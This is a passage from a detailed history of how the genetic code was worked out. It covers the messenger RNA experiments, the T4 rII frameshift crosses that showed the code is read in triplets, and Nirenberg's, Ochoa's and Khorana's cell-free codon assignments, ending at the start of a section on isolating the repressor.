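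The cell stops making the enzyme soon after the inducer is gone, which leads to the same conclusion, but only if the repressor acts on the gene. In that case the repressor can prevent the cell from making new templates but does nothing to the old ones, so the old ones must disappear quickly. If the repressor acted on the templates instead, they could be stable. Jacob and Monod said explicitly in their review that the kinetics require an unstable messenger once one assumes that control operates at the level of the gene.

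Hardly anyone was interested in the unstable intermediate at first. Jacob recalled that when he explained the need for it at a meeting in Copenhagen in 1959, nobody asked a question. Elliot Volkin and Lazarus Astrachan at Oak Ridge had already published an experiment that probably detected it. They briefly gave phage-infected bacteria radioactive phosphorus, then a large excess of ordinary phosphorus. Some of the radioactivity went into an RNA that then became less abundant, so the cell was breaking it down. Neither they nor others recognized what this RNA was for.

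In 1960, Jacob was describing the latest results from Paris at a gathering when Sydney Brenner and Francis Crick suddenly realised that the phage RNA was the intermediate he needed, and began to shout over each other. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Companion to Brenner et al (1961) An unstable intermediate* (2015) places the gathering in Brenner's apartment. The historian Horace Freeland Judson, quoted in *Historical Bibliography*, held that the mating experiment "broke the impasse" in Crick and Brenner's understanding of how the base sequence leads to protein.

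Brenner and Jacob then went to California to test the idea with Matthew Meselson, who knew how to separate molecules by small differences in density. A phage forces the bacterium it infects to make phage proteins. If each ribosome can make only one protein, the infected cell has to build new ribosomes. If ribosomes can make whatever protein a messenger specifies, the cell can use the ones it already has.

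In *An Unstable Intermediate Carrying Information from Genes to Ribosomes for Protein Synthesis*, Brenner, Jacob and Meselson describe how they told old ribosomes from new. They grew bacteria on food containing heavy forms of nitrogen and carbon, so that all the ribosomes were heavy. They then infected the bacteria with phage and moved them to ordinary food, so that any new ribosomes would be light. After the infection they briefly added radioactive sulphur to mark new protein, then spun the contents of the cells in a centrifuge to separate the ribosomes by density.

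The new protein was on the heavy ribosomes. The bacteria were making phage proteins on ribosomes they had built before the phage arrived, so the instructions could not be in the ribosomes' own RNA. In related experiments, Brenner and colleagues marked new RNA instead and found that it attached to ribosomes. When they added an excess of unmarked material, much of the marked RNA disappeared from the ribosomes, as expected of a short-lived messenger.

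Meselson's mentor Linus Pauling asked colleagues in the Soviet Academy of Sciences to purify the heavy carbon, and according to Qiao they needed a year and a two-storey apparatus to do it. Meselson then fed the carbon to algae and fed the algae to the bacteria.

Because this result came from infected cells, it left open whether healthy bacteria also use messengers. François Gros, James Watson and colleagues briefly exposed healthy bacteria to a radioactive label and found that they too contain new RNA that attaches to ribosomes. They called it their working hypothesis that infected and healthy cells make protein in basically the same way. NCCR RNA & Disease's *60th anniversary of two seminal mRNA publications* records that the two papers came out side by side in *Nature* on 13 May 1961. Watson had sent Brenner a telegram asking him to wait. Neither group had isolated the messenger for beta-galactosidase,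 so the lactose genes' messenger was still inferred from how quickly the enzyme appeared and disappeared.

### Doubts about the standard account

Jacob was sceptical of stories like the usual one about the operon, in which Monod noticed that bacteria adapt to lactose, asked how, and followed the question to the operon. He distinguished "day science", the orderly sequence that scientists present in public, from "night science", in which they build hopeful hypotheses and then reject them.

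Blaiseau and Holmes object to how the usual story begins. In his thesis Monod called adaptation "powerless" to explain everything he had seen, and he presented two-phase growth chiefly as a case of suppression. He said in his Nobel lecture that he had been interested in the phenomenon ever since, but his colleague André Lwoff, quoting the sentence in an obituary, replaced "phenomenon" with "enzymatic adaptation". Blaiseau and Holmes believe this misled historians into treating all of Monod's work as a study of adaptation. The distinction matters to the science too, because the 1961 model explained how lactose switches the genes on but not the original puzzle of why the bacteria use glucose first. Biologists later traced part of the answer to a protein that switches genes on, whereas Monod insisted for years that all control works by repression.

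Accounts also differ on where the idea of the repressor came from. Racine credits the physicist Leo Szilard with helping to push Monod and Jacob towards it by suggesting, on a visit to Paris, that an inducer might work by interfering with an inhibition. She adds that Monod was prepared for this idea because he already knew that Szilard and Aaron Novick had found in 1953 that tryptophan blocks the synthesis of its own precursors. In Jacob's version, he saw the parallel between the phage and the lactose genes while Monod was on holiday, and Monod argued against it when he returned. Jacob said in the 2004 interview that Monod did not like giving up his own ideas for other people's, but became an ardent supporter of the repressor once he accepted that it was necessary. These accounts are compatible, but they depend heavily on what the participants remembered years later.

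Racine mainly argues against the belief that biologists first take a system apart and only then study how it works as a whole. Paul Zamecnik's group in Boston worked somewhat like this, separating the contents of liver cells to find out which were necessary for making protein. In Paris, Jacob and Monod instead introduced or damaged genes in whole cells, deduced that there must be a repressor and an operator and how the two are connected, and left others to extract the molecules.

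Credit for discovering messenger RNA is even harder to assign, and nobody has received a Nobel Prize for it. In 1954 Pardee suggested that a piece of RNA might mould a single protein molecule and then become useless, and in his 1958 discussion he explicitly mentioned short-lived templates. Jacob and Monod cited neither in their 1961 review. Qiao wonders whether Pardee had put the idea too cautiously for anyone to notice.

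## Crosses between viruses: showing that the code is read in threes

Without a way to test single codons, geneticists could still ask how many bases make up a codon and how the cell finds where each one begins. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, answered both questions without isolating any DNA, RNA or protein. They collected mutations in one gene of a phage, put them together in twos and threes, and recorded which combinations let the phage grow.

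### A gene with an all-or-none test

The phage was T4, and the gene was rIIB, one of two neighbouring genes in a region of its DNA called rII. Experimenters grow phages on a plate covered with bacteria. Each phage that can multiply leaves a plaque, a clear spot where its descendants have killed the cells. Normal T4 makes plaques on two strains of *E. coli*, called B and K. A phage that has lost either rII gene makes different-looking plaques on B and none on K. It fails on K because that strain carries the DNA of lambda, the dormant phage of Jacob and Wollman's matings. *Evolution of temperate pathogens* notes that the mutants grow well enough on the same bacteria without lambda.

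So an experimenter can breed rII mutants on B and then use K to look for any phage whose genes work again. rII mutants are more than a hundred million times worse at making plaques on K than on B (Losick, 2025, *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*). A single working phage among many millions of mutants therefore makes a plaque visible to the naked eye.

Seymour Benzer had developed this system in the 1950s to measure distances inside a gene. When two phages with different mutations infect the same cell, their DNA can exchange pieces, and a few of the offspring inherit neither mutation. These recombinants become rarer as the mutations get closer together. Benzer made the crosses in strain B and counted the recombinants on strain K. He never found a recombination frequency below a certain level, although he could have detected frequencies orders of magnitude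 lower. The genetic material therefore comes in small indivisible units, and Losick credits Benzer with taking genetics to the level of single nucleotides (a nucleotide is one base with its piece of backbone). The same kind of exchange also produces phages that carry both mutations, so Crick and colleagues could use it to assemble the combinations they wanted.

### Undoing one mutation with another

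Their first mutant, FC 0, came from treating phages with proflavin, an acridine. Acridines are flat molecules that slip between the base pairs of DNA. Crick and colleagues believed that acridines cause the DNA to gain or lose bases, while other chemicals replace one base with another. Their evidence was indirect. About half of the rII mutants made with chemicals that replace bases are "leaky", meaning the gene still partly works. Only 6 of 126 mutants made with acridine yellow were leaky, so acridine mutations evidently disrupt the gene more than replacing one base does.

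Later sequencing supported them. *Frameshift mutations produced by proflavin in bacteriophage T4* reports 48 proflavin mutations in the same gene, 33 of them within a stretch of ten base pairs. Each of those 33 either deleted one base or duplicated one or more.

Crick and colleagues put FC 0 on strain K and picked out the rare phages that grew. One or two of these may have gone back to the original sequence. At least eighteen others still had the FC 0 mutation, plus a second mutation nearby, called a suppressor, that made up for it. When the group separated the suppressors from FC 0 by crossing, they found that each one destroyed the gene's function by itself (one was too unstable to study). Two mutations that each ruin a gene can thus restore its function together. They must be in the same piece of DNA, because infecting a K cell with two phages, each carrying one of the mutations, does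 not help.

One would expect this if the cell reads the gene in groups from a fixed starting point. In the table, an English sentence represents the gene, groups of three letters represent codons, and X is an inserted letter.

| Change | Reading in threes |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD MAN SAW THE DOG RUN OFF |
| One insertion | THE XOL DMA NSA WTH EDO GRU NOF F |
| One insertion, then one deletion | THE XOL DMA SAW THE DOG RUN OFF |
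| Two insertions | THE XOL DXM ANS AWT HED OGR UNO FF |
| Three insertions | THE XOL DXM ANX SAW THE DOG RUN OFF |

Inserting one letter spoils every word after it. Deleting a letter a little further on (the N of MAN) corrects the rest of the sentence, leaving only two wrong words. Two insertions also spoil the rest of the sentence. A third makes the remaining words readable again, and the sentence is now one word longer.

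### Plus, minus and three of a kind

Crick and colleagues called FC 0 a plus mutation, by convention, and its suppressors minus. They put viruses carrying only a suppressor on K, collected suppressors of those, which they called plus, and repeated the process once more. This gave them about eighty mutants, all with mutations in one part of the gene.

If the mutations shift the reading frame, two of the same sign should never repair the gene. The group made fourteen such pairs, and none grew on K. A plus with a minus should usually work, but the cell reads the wrong triplets between the two mutations, and some of these may be unacceptable, for instance because they stand for no amino acid. A sequence can be out of frame in two ways, and the unacceptable triplets will be in different places for each. From the positions of the known suppressors, the group worked out that one kind of shift was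 harmless throughout the region, while the other produced unacceptable triplets in some places. They predicted that 19 of 28 plus-minus pairs would work and 9 would fail, and all 28 came out as predicted. This is impressive evidence because the group had the theory before these results, and it correctly predicted the failures as well as the successes.

This doesn't show how long a codon is, since a code read in fives would give the same results. To find the length, they had to combine mutations in threes. They made five triples of plus mutations and one of minus mutations, and all six triple mutants grew on K. For example, FC 0, FC 40 and FC 38 destroy the gene's function singly or in pairs, but a phage with all three grows.

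Let n be the number of bases in a codon, and suppose a plus mutation shifts the reading frame by m bases. A minus mutation cancels a plus, so it must shift the frame by −m. Shifting by whole codons leaves the frame unchanged, so only the remainder after division by n matters. One plus mutation disrupts the gene, so m is not a multiple of n. Three plus mutations together leave the gene working, so 3m is a multiple of n. If n had no factor of 3, m would also have to be a multiple of n, which it is not. Therefore n is a multiple of 3. In a code read in fours, for example, three single-base insertions would shift the frame by three bases and leave it wrong.

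The group was also lucky that the beginning of the rIIB protein is not essential. Benzer's phage 1589 has a large deletion that removes the region containing all the FC mutations, and its rIIB gene still works to a considerable extent. This mattered because a phage with three insertions makes a protein with at least one extra amino acid and several wrong ones, and most proteins would not tolerate that in an important region.

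### What later sequencing did to the argument

In 1987 Larry Gold and colleagues sequenced several of the 1961 mutants, and Losick argues that biologists overlooked what the results meant for the triples. FC 1, a minus mutation, was an insertion of two bases. Its partners in the minus triple, FC 21 and FC 23, had each lost one base. The net change is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the gene has its original length and the reading frame is restored whether codons have three, four or five bases. All five plus triples contain FC 0, which nobody has sequenced and which may be lost. If FC 0 removed two bases and its partners each added one, the plus triples would also fail to show that codons have three bases.

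Losick instead finds the proof in one of the pairs of mutations. FC 1 adds two bases, FC 38 adds one, and the gene works when it carries both. Three extra bases restore the reading frame, so a codon has three bases.

He is right that the minus triple proves nothing by itself, though textbooks often present the triples as proof. But Crick and colleagues also relied on the sorting into plus and minus, and they stated that the signs need not mean single bases. FC 1 and FC 21 are in the same class because both compensate for plus mutations. Gaining two bases and losing one differ by three bases, so they can have the same effect on the frame only if three bases make a whole number of codons. The sequences and the sorting together therefore confirm the triplet code and exclude a code of six. *Rich Losick’s Farewell Publication Reexamines a Molecular Biology Milestone*, from Harvard's Department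 of Molecular and Cellular Biology, mentions that two colleagues, Sean Eddy and Craig Hunter, also thought Crick and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 1961, while Losick thought they had overstated their case. Brenner himself called the theory a "house of cards" whose parts one had to accept together.

### A fixed start and a degenerate code

The frame shifts are good evidence that the cell counts from a fixed point. If something like a comma marked every codon, one extra base would spoil only the codon it fell in. Crick and colleagues tested the idea further with deletion 1589, which also removes the end of the neighbouring gene, rIIA, and whatever separates the two genes. Normally a mutation in rIIA has no effect on rIIB. In phages with the deletion, an acridine-type mutation near the start of rIIA stopped rIIB from working, and adding a suppressor in rIIA made it work again. The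 cell was reading the two damaged genes as one, so a frame error in the first carried on into the second.

They also combined 1589 with ten other deletions in rIIA. Three of these stopped rIIB from working and seven did not. The group guessed that each of the seven had removed a multiple of three bases.

The experiments also suggested that the code is degenerate, with more than one triplet for most amino acids. Suppose only 20 of the 64 triplets had a meaning. Treating the triplets in a shifted stretch as random, the chance that ten in a row all mean something is

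(20/64)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000009

or about one in 110,000. Suppressors would then have to be extremely close to the mutation they correct. In fact, the suppressors of FC 0 were scattered over about a tenth of the gene, which the group supposed might specify some 200 amino acids. Crick's old comma-free code, with nothing but nonsense out of frame, would do worse still. Degeneracy also helped with an old puzzle: the proportions of the four bases differ greatly between species of bacteria, while the proportions of amino acids in their proteins differ only moderately.

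The group could not quite rule out codons of six bases. Six-base codons would give the same results if every mutation shifted the frame by an even number of bases, and some rough estimates of codon length were closer to six than to three. Against this, four acridine mutations at or near one site included two of each sign, and two mutations made with another chemical, hydrazine, were both minus. For codons to have six bases, both chemicals would have to add or remove bases mainly in even numbers. That seemed unlikely, but nobody understood how the chemicals worked well enough to be certain. *A breakthrough from 60 years ago* (Cobb, 2021) therefore describes the paper as showing that the code was "almost certainly" based on groups of three.

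The crosses also did not show which amino acid any codon stands for, because a plaque on strain K shows only that a gene works again. Crick and colleagues had no direct evidence that rIIB makes a protein, and their results would have been much the same if the cell read the gene from the other end.

### Checking against proteins

Abnormal human haemoglobins, like the mutants of tobacco mosaic virus, are hard to reconcile with an overlapping code. In each one that chemists had studied in detail by 1961, a single amino acid had changed. In sickle-cell haemoglobin, for example, valine replaces one glutamic acid.

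The frameshift theory predicted that a plus-minus double mutant would have a whole run of changed amino acids, from the site of one mutation to the site of the other, whereas two ordinary mutations would change at most two. Crick and colleagues suggested testing this on lysozyme, an enzyme that T4 uses to break open bacteria, because other researchers were already studying both its gene and its chemistry. Terzaghi, Okada and colleagues (1966) reported such a run in *Change of a sequence of amino acids in phage T4 lysozyme*. The normal enzyme has serine, proline, serine, leucine and asparagine, and the double mutant has valine, histidine, histidine, leucine and methionine in their place.

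By then biologists had the codon table and could work out what had happened to the bases. As Macmillan's textbook points out, the change fits the loss of an A followed by the gain of a G:

| | Codons |
|---|---|
| Normal | AGU CCA UCA CUU AAU |
| Double mutant | GUC CAU CAC UUA AUG |

Removing the first A from the upper row and adding a G at the end gives the lower row. The leucine is unchanged because CUU and UUA both code for it, so the code's degeneracy is visible in the protein as well.

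This reasoning assumes that a gene and its protein run in the same order, with the first part of the gene specifying the first part of the protein, and so on. Searls notes that Gamow had simply postulated this colinearity. Two groups proved it in 1964. Charles Yanofsky and his colleagues at Stanford studied an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to make tryptophan. They collected mutants with one wrong amino acid in the enzyme, mapped the mutations by crossing the bacteria, and located each wrong amino acid by cutting the protein into fragments. The mutations were in the same order along the gene as the wrong amino acids were along the protein.

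Anand Sarabhai, Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge used T4 again, this time with "amber" mutants, which cannot grow in ordinary bacteria but can grow in certain strains that compensate for the mutation. The mutants are named after Harris Bernstein, a Caltech student whose surname is German for amber. According to *Therapeutic promise of engineered nonsense suppressor tRNAs*, colleagues persuaded him to help pick thousands of plaques by promising to name the mutants after him. An amber mutation ends the protein chain early. Sarabhai and his colleagues studied a set of these mutations in the gene for the main protein of the phage's head. Each mutant made only the first part of the protein, and the fragment was longer when the mutation was further along the gene.

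## Cell-free chemistry: assigning the codons, 1961 to 1966

The crosses between viruses showed that the cell reads a gene three bases at a time, but no cross could connect a codon with an amino acid. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made the first such connection in May 1961, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. They used a cell-free system that they had set up to test whether messenger RNA exists.

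### The search for a messenger

Nirenberg was an enzyme chemist who had never worked on protein synthesis when he took up the problem in 1959. He planned to add RNA or DNA to an extract of broken bacteria and see which made it produce more protein. In a memoir, *Historical review: Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), he recalls describing the plan to Bruce Ames, another young scientist at the NIH, who called it suicidal. Nirenberg expected to need two years just to get the system working, at a time when he was supposed to be proving himself.

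At first Nirenberg tried to make a single enzyme, penicillinase. RNA from bacteria that produce it all the time raised the yield by only 10 to 15 per cent, so he needed a more sensitive test. Matthaei, a plant physiologist, then joined him as a postdoctoral fellow. They began to measure all the protein the extract made by the amount of radioactive amino acid it contained, as Zamecnik's group in Boston had done. They saw immediately that RNA from ribosomes stimulated protein synthesis and that DNA did not.

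Three small technical changes then made the work much faster. Bacterial extracts had to be prepared fresh for each experiment until Nirenberg found a way to freeze and thaw them with little loss of activity. The extracts also made a good deal of protein without added RNA, because they still contained the cell's own messenger RNA. Nirenberg and Matthaei therefore incubated them for 40 minutes with an enzyme that destroys DNA. The extracts could no longer make new messengers, the old ones broke down, and protein synthesis almost stopped until someone added RNA.

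The last change was to wash protein samples on filters. To measure the radioactivity in protein, biochemists precipitated the protein with trichloroacetic acid, then removed the leftover free amino acids by repeatedly spinning and resuspending the precipitate. One evening Nirenberg tried washing it on a filter instead and got identical results. In his Nobel lecture he estimated that the filters alone made each experiment about four times as fast. With all three changes, he and Matthaei could do in a day what had taken 8 to 10 days. Their first paper on synthetic RNA still describes the older washing method, so the filters probably mattered most later, when there were far more samples.

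### Twenty mixtures

RNA from yeast and tobacco mosaic virus also worked, but it increased the incorporation of every amino acid the two men tested. They needed a simpler RNA to connect a sequence with an amino acid. Marianne Grunberg-Manago and Severo Ochoa in New York had discovered an enzyme, polynucleotide phosphorylase, that links bases into RNA in random order. If a chemist supplies only U, the enzyme makes poly-U, an RNA containing no other base.

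Nirenberg obtained some poly-U from colleagues at the NIH, then went to Berkeley for about a month to work on the virus RNA. He left Matthaei instructions to make up twenty mixtures, each containing all twenty amino acids but with a different one radioactive. Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, dates the test to 27 May 1961. Only the mixture with radioactive phenylalanine responded, and Matthaei telephoned Berkeley with the news.

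Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, reported that poly-U raised the radioactivity from labelled phenylalanine in protein from 44 counts a minute to 39,800. Poly-A and poly-C had no such effect. Poly-U had little effect on seventeen other amino acids, though the count for one group of eleven, which included leucine, rose from 276 to 899. Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues, in *Approximation of genetic code via cell-free protein synthesis directed by template RNA* (1963), reported more exactly that about 3 per cent as much leucine as phenylalanine went into the product. The extract evidently made some mistakes, but they hardly mattered because the phenylalanine signal was so much stronger.

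Nirenberg thought nobody would believe the result unless he could show that the product was a chain of phenylalanines. He went to a laboratory downstairs for advice and found only Michael Sela there. Sela told him that polyphenylalanine is insoluble in most liquids but dissolves in a mixture of hydrobromic and acetic acids. The radioactive product behaved the same way. Fifteen years later Nirenberg learned that Sela had discovered that the mixture dissolves polyphenylalanine by using the wrong solvent, and that nobody else had known it.

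Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that one or more U's appeared to be the code for phenylalanine. In later experiments the extract used about one phenylalanine for every 1.5 U's present, which would suggest a codon of one or two bases. But ribosomes can translate the same piece of RNA several times, so this ratio does not give the length of a codon. By the end of the year the viral crosses had shown that the length was three bases, which made the first codon UUU.

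### The poly-A near misses

At least two other laboratories had the same idea but used poly-A. Mirko Beljanski spent a year on it in Ochoa's laboratory, and Alfred Tissières tried it in James Watson's. Neither detected any product, although poly-A does work. AAA stands for lysine, and the extract makes chains of lysine. These chains are strongly basic, and trichloroacetic acid does not precipitate them. Beljanski and Tissières measured the precipitate, but the radioactivity they were looking for stayed in the liquid.

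Nirenberg's group had trouble with lysine too. In 1963 it reported on an RNA with five A's for every C, which must have contained a lot of AAA, yet lysine in the precipitate barely rose above background. The acid probably failed to precipitate the product here as well. Nirenberg and Matthaei had been lucky to start with poly-U, whose product is insoluble in almost everything.

### RNA in known proportions

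Nirenberg presented the poly-U result that summer at a congress in Moscow, to about 35 people. Crick then invited him to repeat the talk at a large symposium. Soon afterwards, when Nirenberg spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Peter Lengyel came up from the audience and announced that he and others in Ochoa's laboratory had used RNAs made of several bases to get other amino acids into protein. Ochoa had a large laboratory, a stock of these RNAs ready to use and a Nobel Prize for the enzyme that makes them. Nirenberg flew home depressed. The next morning, a Saturday, he met his colleague Robert Martin in the library, and Martin put aside his own research to start making RNAs of several bases that weekend.

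In interviews with Ruth Harris, published as *Translating the Code of Life*, Nirenberg said that he visited Ochoa hoping they might be less competitive once they had met. Ochoa gave him tea and introduced his staff, but the two men found no way to share the work. For the next few years their groups published their results paper by paper. Nirenberg was somewhat repelled to find that he enjoyed the competition.

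The method both groups used depends on simple probability. Because polynucleotide phosphorylase adds bases at random, the proportions of the bases determine how often each triplet occurs. Take an RNA that is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent C:

AAA: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

each triplet with two A's and one C: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

each triplet with one A and two C's: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

If AAA counts as 100, the others count as 25 and 6.25, and CCC as about 1.6. An amino acid that goes into protein a quarter as often as lysine should therefore have a codon with two A's and one C. The codon table as biologists now know it gives these expected amounts:

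| Amino acid | Codons in this RNA | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine | AAA | 100 |
| Threonine | ACA, ACC | 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 |
| Asparagine | AAC | 25 |
| Glutamine | CAA | 25 |
| Proline | CCA, CCC | 6.25 + 1.6 = 7.8 |
| Histidine | CAC | 6.25 |

Nirenberg's group made five RNAs with different proportions of A and C and compared the amount of each amino acid incorporated into protein with the calculated codon frequencies. Histidine fitted a codon with one A and two C's, and asparagine and glutamine fitted codons with two A's and one C. The experiment also supported the triplet code, since A and C can form only four two-letter codons, too few for the six amino acids that were incorporated.

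Threonine fitted either two triplets or a single pair of bases, and no choice of proportions could have decided between them. If p is the proportion of A and q the proportion of C, the frequencies of ACA and ACC add up to

p²q + pq² = pq(p + q) = pq

because p + q = 1, and pq is also the frequency of the pair AC.

These measurements can't determine the order of the bases, for a similar reason. AAC, ACA and CAA all have the frequency p²q, whatever p and q are. Asparagine, glutamine and threonine each have one of these three codons, so all six ways of assigning them predict the same amounts of each amino acid. The 1963 paper compared the state of the code to an anagram whose letters are known but not their order.

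### How far to trust the compositions

Many of the measurements agreed well with the calculation. In an RNA with 76 per cent U and 24 per cent G, a triplet with two U's and one G should be 32 per cent as common as UUU. Nirenberg's group measured valine, leucine and cysteine at 37, 36 and 35 per cent of phenylalanine.

Yet a good fit could hide a missing codon. In an RNA with 39 per cent U and 61 per cent C, serine went into protein 1.6 times as often as phenylalanine. That is what one expects if phenylalanine has only UUU and serine has one codon with two U's and one C. In fact each has two codons in this RNA: UUU and UUC for phenylalanine, UCU and UCC for serine. If r is the ratio of C to U, the expected ratio of serine to phenylalanine is

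(r + r²)/(1 + r) = r

which is the same as for one codon each.

The group also got some codons wrong. At first every codon seemed to contain a U, which the group suspected was an effect of the assay. It had provisionally given lysine a codon with one U and two A's, and glutamic acid a codon with one each of U, G and A, but neither amino acid has a codon containing U. Nor could the group explain at the time why methionine went into protein with an RNA of only U and G, since all of that RNA's triplets already seemed to belong to other amino acids. Matthaei spent about a month looking for impurities and found none. Methionine probably went in because GUG can signal the start of a protein, and in bacteria the first amino acid is a form of methionine.

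Mutant proteins provided a check that did not depend on the extracts. Nitrous acid changes C to U and A to G in the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus. In the mutants it produced, phenylalanine had replaced serine more than once, as expected if serine has a codon with two U's and a C. Nearly all the other repeated replacements also fitted one of these changes. The two laboratories eventually assigned base compositions to about fifty codons, and Nirenberg's group confirmed 43 of these when it determined the order of the bases.

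### The order of the bases

The method for finding the order of bases in a codon came from an experiment on an early step in protein synthesis. Other biochemists had found that poly-U makes the transfer RNA carrying phenylalanine stick to ribosomes before any amino acids are joined. Nirenberg wondered how short an RNA could be and still do this. If three bases were enough, he could test one codon at a time without making any protein.

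The assay again used a filter. Nirenberg and Philip Leder mixed ribosomes, a short piece of RNA, and transfer RNA loaded with a radioactive amino acid, then poured the mixture through a disc of cellulose nitrate. The disc traps ribosomes and anything attached to them but lets free transfer RNA through, so radioactivity on the disc means that the codon and the transfer RNA match. In the first experiment, UUU caused binding, but UU did not. With lysine's transfer RNA, AA caused almost no binding, while AAA caused as much as a chain of four or five A's. These results showed that a codon has three bases, independently of the evidence from the viral crosses and the random RNAs.

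The method could distinguish triplets that contained the same bases in a different order. Experiments with random RNA had not been able to tell apart the three triplets with two U's and one G. Tested as separate molecules, GUU bound the transfer RNA for valine, UGU the one for cysteine and UUG the one for leucine. Ochoa gave up the competition in 1964, when Nirenberg reported the method.

No laboratory had most of the 64 triplets, and making them became the main difficulty. Leder saw an advertisement offering half a gram of each of the sixteen possible pairs of bases at $1,500 a pair, and the laboratory ordered the whole set. Only fifteen arrived, because United States customs officers had used up the other testing it for drugs. The group then used two enzymes to add a third base to the pairs. Polynucleotide phosphorylase added it at one end. An enzyme that normally cuts RNA, but can join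 pieces when there is plenty of methanol, added it at the other. Leon Heppel had mentioned this use of the enzyme in a single sentence of an earlier paper, and Merton Bernfield made about half the triplets with it. Nirenberg, in a hurry, once told Thomas Caskey to break up a very large batch of poly-A without a trial run, and they lost all of it.

The group took a year to make the triplets and test each with twenty preparations of transfer RNA. This search of 1,280 combinations had been impossible while theorists could only test complete codes.

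### Khorana's repeating polymers

Binding to a ribosome is only one step in making a protein, so a triplet could conceivably bind one amino acid's transfer RNA yet code for a different amino acid in a growing chain. Gobind Khorana, an organic chemist at the University of Wisconsin, avoided relying on binding by making long RNAs in which a short sequence repeats and analysing the proteins they produced.

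Chemists could not yet synthesise long RNA of known sequence. Khorana describes his solution in *Nucleic acid synthesis in the study of the genetic code* (1968). He built short pieces of DNA chemically, such as TC repeated six times and its partner, AG repeated six times. An enzyme that copies DNA extended these into long molecules with the same repeats. A second enzyme copied the DNA into RNA. Khorana supplied only the bases for the RNA he wanted, so this enzyme could copy only one of the two strands.

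If codons are triplets that do not overlap, a ribosome reading RNA that repeats UC meets UCU and CUC alternately, so the product should alternate between two amino acids. It did, between serine and leucine. When a group of three bases repeats, the result depends on where the ribosome starts. UUCUUCUUC can be read as repeated UUC, UCU or CUU, so it should yield three different chains, each made of a single amino acid. Khorana generally found three chains with such repeats. Repeating RNA also suited a crude extract, whose enzymes cut up RNA, because a fragment still has the same repeating sequence.

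The extracts used in these experiments happened to contain much more magnesium than a cell does, which allowed ribosomes to begin anywhere on an RNA without a start signal. Poly-U has no start signal, so the 1961 experiment presumably also depended on the excess magnesium.

Khorana determined which end of the messenger is read first, a question the viral crosses had left open, by analysing the repeating products of two RNAs made of four-base repeats. RNA that repeats UAUC contains the codons UAU, CUA, UCU and AUC in that order, which gives tyrosine, leucine, serine and isoleucine. Ribosomes travelling the other way would meet the same codons in reverse order and put isoleucine after tyrosine.

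Nirenberg told Harris that the repeating polymers gave little new information, because his group had already worked out most of the codons. He had published 54 of them before Khorana's group reported its own binding tests with chemically made triplets. The polymers were still a valuable check, because if an error peculiar to the binding assay had led to a wrong codon assignment, they would have produced a different protein from the one predicted.

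### The codons that end a protein

Two of Khorana's RNAs, one repeating UAG and the other AUG, gave two chains instead of three. Each contains a codon that stops protein synthesis, UAG in the first and UGA in the second. Geneticists had discovered such codons before chemists could explain them.

In 1962 Benzer and Sewell Champe also used a phage with its two rII genes joined. They inferred that a mutation in the first gene had turned a meaningful codon into one the cell could not read, so everything after it was lost. The shortened head proteins of the amber mutants then showed that such a codon ends the protein chain.

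Geneticists could identify a stop codon from the amino acids that appeared in its place after a further mutation. When a mutation changes a stop codon into one for an amino acid, the cell makes the whole protein again, with that amino acid where the chain used to end. Alan Garen's group studied these replacements at one position in a bacterial enzyme, normally occupied by tryptophan. If single-base changes to the stop codon can produce codons for tryptophan (UGG), lysine (AAA or AAG) and tyrosine (UAU or UAC), the stop codon must be UAG, because only UAG is one base away from a codon for each of them. Brenner's group and Garen's both published evidence on the stop codons in 1965, and researchers identified UGA as the third, after UAA and UAG, in 1967.

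Chemists later confirmed all three stop codons in the test tube. Caskey and Leder's *The RNA code* describes an assay that starts with a ribosome holding the first, radioactive amino acid of a protein on its transfer RNA. Adding UAA, UAG or UGA releases the amino acid. In ordinary cells, proteins called release factors recognise these codons and no transfer RNA does, so a search that matched triplets with loaded transfer RNAs could not identify the stop codons directly.

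### Three dates for the finished code

Some histories say that biologists completed the code in 1965, by which time Nirenberg's laboratory had determined the order of the bases in most codons. In his memoir, Nirenberg dates the work from 1961 to 1966, from poly-U to the full table of amino acids. Caskey and Leder also end in 1966, but count seven years because they start with his first experiments in 1959. The end date becomes 1967 if the third stop codon is included, and Khorana's work on the code also ended that year. These dates are compatible because they mark different events. The first and last codons were assigned about six years apart, and the great majority of the assignments took five years.

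### Wobble, and codes that differ

Once the order was known, it became clear that codons for the same amino acid usually differ only in the third base. For example, GCU, GCC, GCA and GCG all stand for alanine. A mutation in the third position therefore often leaves the protein unchanged. Some chemically similar amino acids also have similar codons. Codons with U in the middle all stand for amino acids that repel water, such as phenylalanine, leucine and valine.

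Crick explained the pattern in 1966 with what he called wobble. A transfer RNA recognises a codon with three bases called the anticodon. The first two bases of the codon must pair with the anticodon in the usual way, but the third can pair more freely, so one transfer RNA can recognise several codons. Robert Holley, who had just determined the complete sequence of an alanine transfer RNA from yeast, gave Nirenberg a purified sample. Nirenberg and Leder found that it recognised GCU, GCC and GCA. The anticodon base that pairs with the third base of these codons is hypoxanthine, an unusual base that can pair with U, C or A.

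Nirenberg's group had worked out the codon table with extracts of *E. coli*. Caskey and Richard Marshall then tested transfer RNAs from a toad and a hamster and found essentially the same code. Nirenberg was moved that the squirrel outside his window and the tree it sat in used the same instructions. Caskey was disappointed because he had hoped for differences.

Valášek, Lukeš and Paris (2023), in *Stops making sense*, count about 32 known exceptions to the standard codon table. The most extreme are a few single-celled organisms in which all three stop codons also code for amino acids. In one of them, *Blastocrithidia nonstop*, UAA and UAG code for glutamic acid because the organism has acquired extra transfer RNAs with matching anticodons. UGA codes for tryptophan because of two much smaller changes. One stem of the tryptophan transfer RNA has four base pairs instead of five, which helps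 it pair with UGA, and an altered amino acid in the release factor makes that protein worse at recognising UGA as a stop.

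## Isolating the molecules: what the operon model got right and wrong

The Paris experiments did not show what the repressor is made of, how many copies of it a cell contains, or whether it acts on DNA. Answering these questions required chemistry, which confirmed most of the Paris scheme and corrected two parts of it.

### Lactose genes under a different operator

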